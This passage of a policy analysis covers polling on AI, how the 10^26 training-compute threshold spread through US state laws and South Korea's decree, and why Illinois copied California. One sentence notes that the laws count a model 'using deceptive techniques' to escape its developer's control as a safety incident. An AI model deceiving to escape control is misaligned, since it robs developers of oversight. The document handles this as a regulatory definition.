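Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though they still rank it behind inflation and the economy. Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. That period includes both Mythos and the breaches, but the rise may or may not be a response to either.

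According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs and 33% for human extinction. This is consistent with the breaches having raised fear of hacking, but a single poll can't show whether that fear grew after July.

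Greater public attention to AI need not lead to frontier rules, because voters may care about other AI issues. In the same poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres. Hochul has responded to that concern too, signing an order that temporarily halts construction of very large new data centres, according to Infobae. A politician who wants to respond to worries about AI can focus on local issues like this, or on jobs, without addressing training compute.

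Voters who do care about AI also lack an obvious party to reward. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but few thought either party was better at handling AI. The poll also found that 67% disapproved of Trump's record on AI. Democrats could benefit from that disapproval, but it doesn't show which rule they should propose.

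Polls don't show clearly who the public wants to regulate AI. Navigator Research found that people most trust independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI. A Harvard/Harris poll in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to do it. A legislator could use the first result to argue for outside audits and the second to argue for a licensing board.

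Salience could explain differences between governments if it was higher in the adopting states and countries before they acted. No survey appears to have measured it in the same way in, say, Illinois and Pennsylvania before the votes of May 2026. Without such figures, it is too easy to assume that the issue was salient wherever a law passed.

### How the 10^26 threshold spread

Governments have copied one another's definitions. Biden's executive order introduced 10^26 operations as an interim threshold in October 2023. The same figure then appeared in California's SB 1047 in 2024, in SB 53 in 2025, and in the laws of New York and Illinois. Biden's officials had set the threshold above every existing model. Models have since crossed it, but the figure remained in use after the order ended. The states did not copy the order's requirement to report training runs.

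South Korea's decree also uses 10^26, but it is unclear whether Korean officials took the figure from the United States. A matching round number is weak evidence of copying, since two governments choosing at random among 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 would agree a third of the time. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 only weeks after Biden's order, so other governments did not automatically adopt the American figure.

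The evidence is much stronger for the three state laws, because they share several arbitrary numbers.

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
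| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

The California and Illinois laws also share wording. Both define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", and both count it as a safety incident if a model "uses deceptive techniques" to escape its developer's control in a way that increases catastrophic risk. Two drafters are unlikely to have arrived at all of this independently, and Mondaq describes California's law as a model for the Illinois one.

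Illinois lawmakers evidently chose which provisions to copy, and not all of them came from California's law. The state's 72-hour deadline matches New York's, and its audits resemble those that California's legislature had removed from SB 53.

The definitions have spread much further than the laws. Utah's failed HB 286 used the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, and the FRONTIER Act also uses 10^26. Any state can copy SB 53, but only two have enacted a law like it. Copying an existing law saves drafting work and reassures companies that already comply with it, but the bill still needs a majority to pass.

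### Learning, competition and imitation

Illinois could have had several reasons for copying California. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden distinguish between learning from another government's results, competing with it for business, and imitating it to resemble it. They studied how smoking restrictions spread among American cities and found that imitation had the most short-lived effect.

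New York and Illinois had little time to see what worked in California's SB 53 and what needed changing. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act before SB 53 took effect, and Illinois's legislature voted when SB 53 had been in force for less than five months. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still described California as being at the beginning of implementation. But legislators could have learned from SB 53's passage that a disclosure law could win a governor's signature and the support of a leading developer, whereas SB 1047 had been vetoed.

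Competition would usually push states to offer developers weaker rules than their neighbours, but Illinois did the opposite when it added audits. A weaker law would also attract few developers because, according to Mondaq, each state's law applies to any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state. There would be better evidence of competition if a legislature raised its law's threshold or cut developers' duties after a company threatened to move, and its members gave that as the reason.

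Imitation fits the shared definitions better. A legislature that simply wanted to follow a respected leader would adopt the leader's numbers without studying them and keep them after the original reason had gone, as happened with 10^26. But a legislature might also copy the definitions to spare companies the cost of complying with three different sets. This motive, usually called harmonisation, would produce almost the same text. Drafting notes and committee hearings could help to distinguish the two motives, since lawmakers who wanted to reduce compliance costs would probably have said so.

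California's yearly review of its definitions could provide a clearer test. Suppose the state raises its threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 because too many harmless models have crossed the current one. If New York and Illinois examine the same evidence and then change their own thresholds, they are learning. If they switch at once and explain that companies need a single standard, they are harmonising. If they switch at once and cite only California's decision, imitation is the best explanation.
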